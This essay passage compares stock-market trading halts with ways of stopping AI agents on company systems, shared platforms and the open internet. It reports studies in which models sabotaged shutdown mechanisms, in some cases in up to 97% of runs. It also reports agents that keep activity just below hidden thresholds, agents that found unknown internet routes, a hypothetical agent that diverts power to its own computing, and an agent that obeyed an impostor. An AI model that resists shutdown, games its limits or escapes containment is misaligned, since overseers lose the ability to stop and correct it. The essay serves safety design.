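A market-wide trading halt is mostly a networked stop, because many exchanges have to stop together. Not every deployment of AI agents belongs in the hardest category, where Perez puts them. Stopping an isolated test can be as simple as stopping an escalator. An agent halfway through a company's payroll needs a sequenced stop, because otherwise some staff would be paid twice or not at all. A platform where several firms' agents work together is more like a railway.

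Reid and colleagues offer a compatible classification of deployments, based on who governs the agents. One organisation may control all of them, several may share a platform under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The market comparison depends on six premises, and fewer of them hold at each step from the first arrangement to the last.

| Premise | One company | Shared platform | Open internet |
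|---|---|---|---|
| All activity passes through one place | Yes, if agents have no other route | Only for activity on the platform | No |
| Everyone can see one number that signals trouble | No, but staff can watch several measures | Possible, but agents could exploit it | No |
| The pause is safe | Usually for tests, not always for live work | Depends on each member's use | Nobody can know |
| The operator can cancel what has happened | Often, with backups | Between members, if the rules allow it | Rarely |
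| Participants do not work against the halt | Not certain | Not certain | No |
| Someone has clear authority | Yes, if the company assigns it | Yes, if members agree to it | No |

### The six premises

An exchange can halt trading because every trade on it goes through its computers. Tomašev and colleagues try to recreate this by separating their marketplace from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, with controlled gateways in between. They acknowledge that agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, so a failure could also spread through any useful gateway. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) predicts that without deliberate design, the agent economy will be closely connected to the human one. Even a single company needs to test whether all its agents' activity goes through systems it controls, since OpenAI's agents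 twice found routes to the internet that the company did not know about.

AI agents have no single public measure like the S&P 500 that could trigger a halt, because a rise in transactions could reflect either a runaway failure or ordinary heavy use. Publishing a limit could also make it ineffective, since Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below a fixed threshold. They recommend limits that change and that participants cannot see. Secrecy gives up some of the benefit that the designers of the American market halts claimed for publishing the limits. A platform could compromise by keeping the thresholds secret but publishing what a halt would stop, how long it might last and how activity would resume.

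Some failures are visible in a sequence of actions even when no single action looks alarming. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. If that result held outside the study, such a monitor would reduce *T* more than any faster decision could, because it might stop an agent before it did any harm.

Investors dislike being unable to sell, but they own the same shares after a 15-minute trading halt as before it. An AI agent halted between two linked actions may have taken money from one account without adding it to another. Tomašev and colleagues exempt essential activity from their system-wide pause, so someone has to list the essential agents beforehand. A faulty agent on that list would keep running during the pause. Perez imagines an agent that manages a country's electricity and diverts power to its own computing,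 shutting down the plants that supply most of the drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which could take days to recover.

To help cancel agents' harmful actions, a platform could keep the kind of records that let an exchange revoke trades. Tomašev and colleagues propose a log that nobody can alter. They also suggest that agents put down a deposit before taking on high-risk tasks, which would go to the injured party if the agent acted maliciously or negligently. For many kinds of harm, compensation is more realistic than reversal. But it depends on knowing who owned the agent, and a deposit big enough to cover a serious break-in would keep most owners out.

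Traders may rush to sell before an exchange halts trading, but they cannot trade there once the halt begins. Some AI models, however, have interfered with the stop itself. Perez reports that in more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, made most of them more likely to resist.

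These situations were artificial, and Perez also cites tests in realistic, harmless settings where resistance to shutdown was much rarer, at about 16%. Even that rate is far too high for a safety control that relies on the agent's cooperation. Reid and colleagues' first control is therefore unreliable if the supervising agent has to pass on the shutdown signal. The program that runs the agents should send the signal instead, and should be able to cut off an agent that does not respond.

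A company can make clear who may stop its agents, and a platform can do so in its terms. That authority also has to be secure. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. A widely available stop command would give attackers an easy way to disable a competitor's or a hospital's agents.

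Railways offer a possible model for platforms. Any passenger can raise an alarm, but drivers and controllers check it and coordinate the response. Similarly, a platform could let any member report another member's agents. The platform would slow the reported agents automatically, and its staff would decide whether to stop them. No one does the controllers' job across the open internet, and existing and proposed government powers cover only the companies and systems within each country's law.

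### Arguments for and against copying markets

The case for copying markets is that an exchange can halt trading without controlling the participants or understanding what has gone wrong, as it did in the five-second futures pause of May 2010. AI agents depend on access just as traders do, since they need a model, computing power, accounts and often a way to pay. If the companies that provide these had circuit breakers, they could stop a group of agents whatever its aims.

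One objection is that agents can often find another provider. Breeden noted that freely available models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and someone who runs such a model on their own computers does not need a provider. A halt by the main providers might therefore stop most copies of a spreading agent but not all. Supporters of halts can reply that even half an hour's delay is valuable because it gives defenders time to repair the weakness the agent exploits. This reply is fair when a repair is ready or easy to make, but much weaker when nobody yet knows how the agent is getting in.

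A more basic objection is that a pause alone does not correct a faulty agent. A trading halt can work without any repair because a lower price attracts buyers, and the pause gives them time to arrive. An agent that restarts after 15 minutes with the same instructions and access will probably do the same thing again, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Tomašev and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their restart rule requires a diagnosis instead of a fixed wait. Adding a trial stage like that of a software circuit breaker, in which a few agents resume first with limited access, would improve the rule further. The market model's automatic trigger is therefore worth copying, but not its timed reopening. Halts will last longer as a result, so false alarms will be more disruptive than they are on an exchange.

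An automatic halt seems workable on a shared platform if members accept the operator's authority when they join. On the open internet, the most practical protection is for each service to limit or block the agents that reach it, as Hugging Face did. This raises the doubling time by leaving agents fewer places to go, though it does not stop them at their source. The NCSC's advice to make agents identifiable would help, because a service could then ask the owner of the agents attacking it to stop them. But if all services blocked every agent at the same moment, they could cause a breakdown like the one in the Flash Crash.
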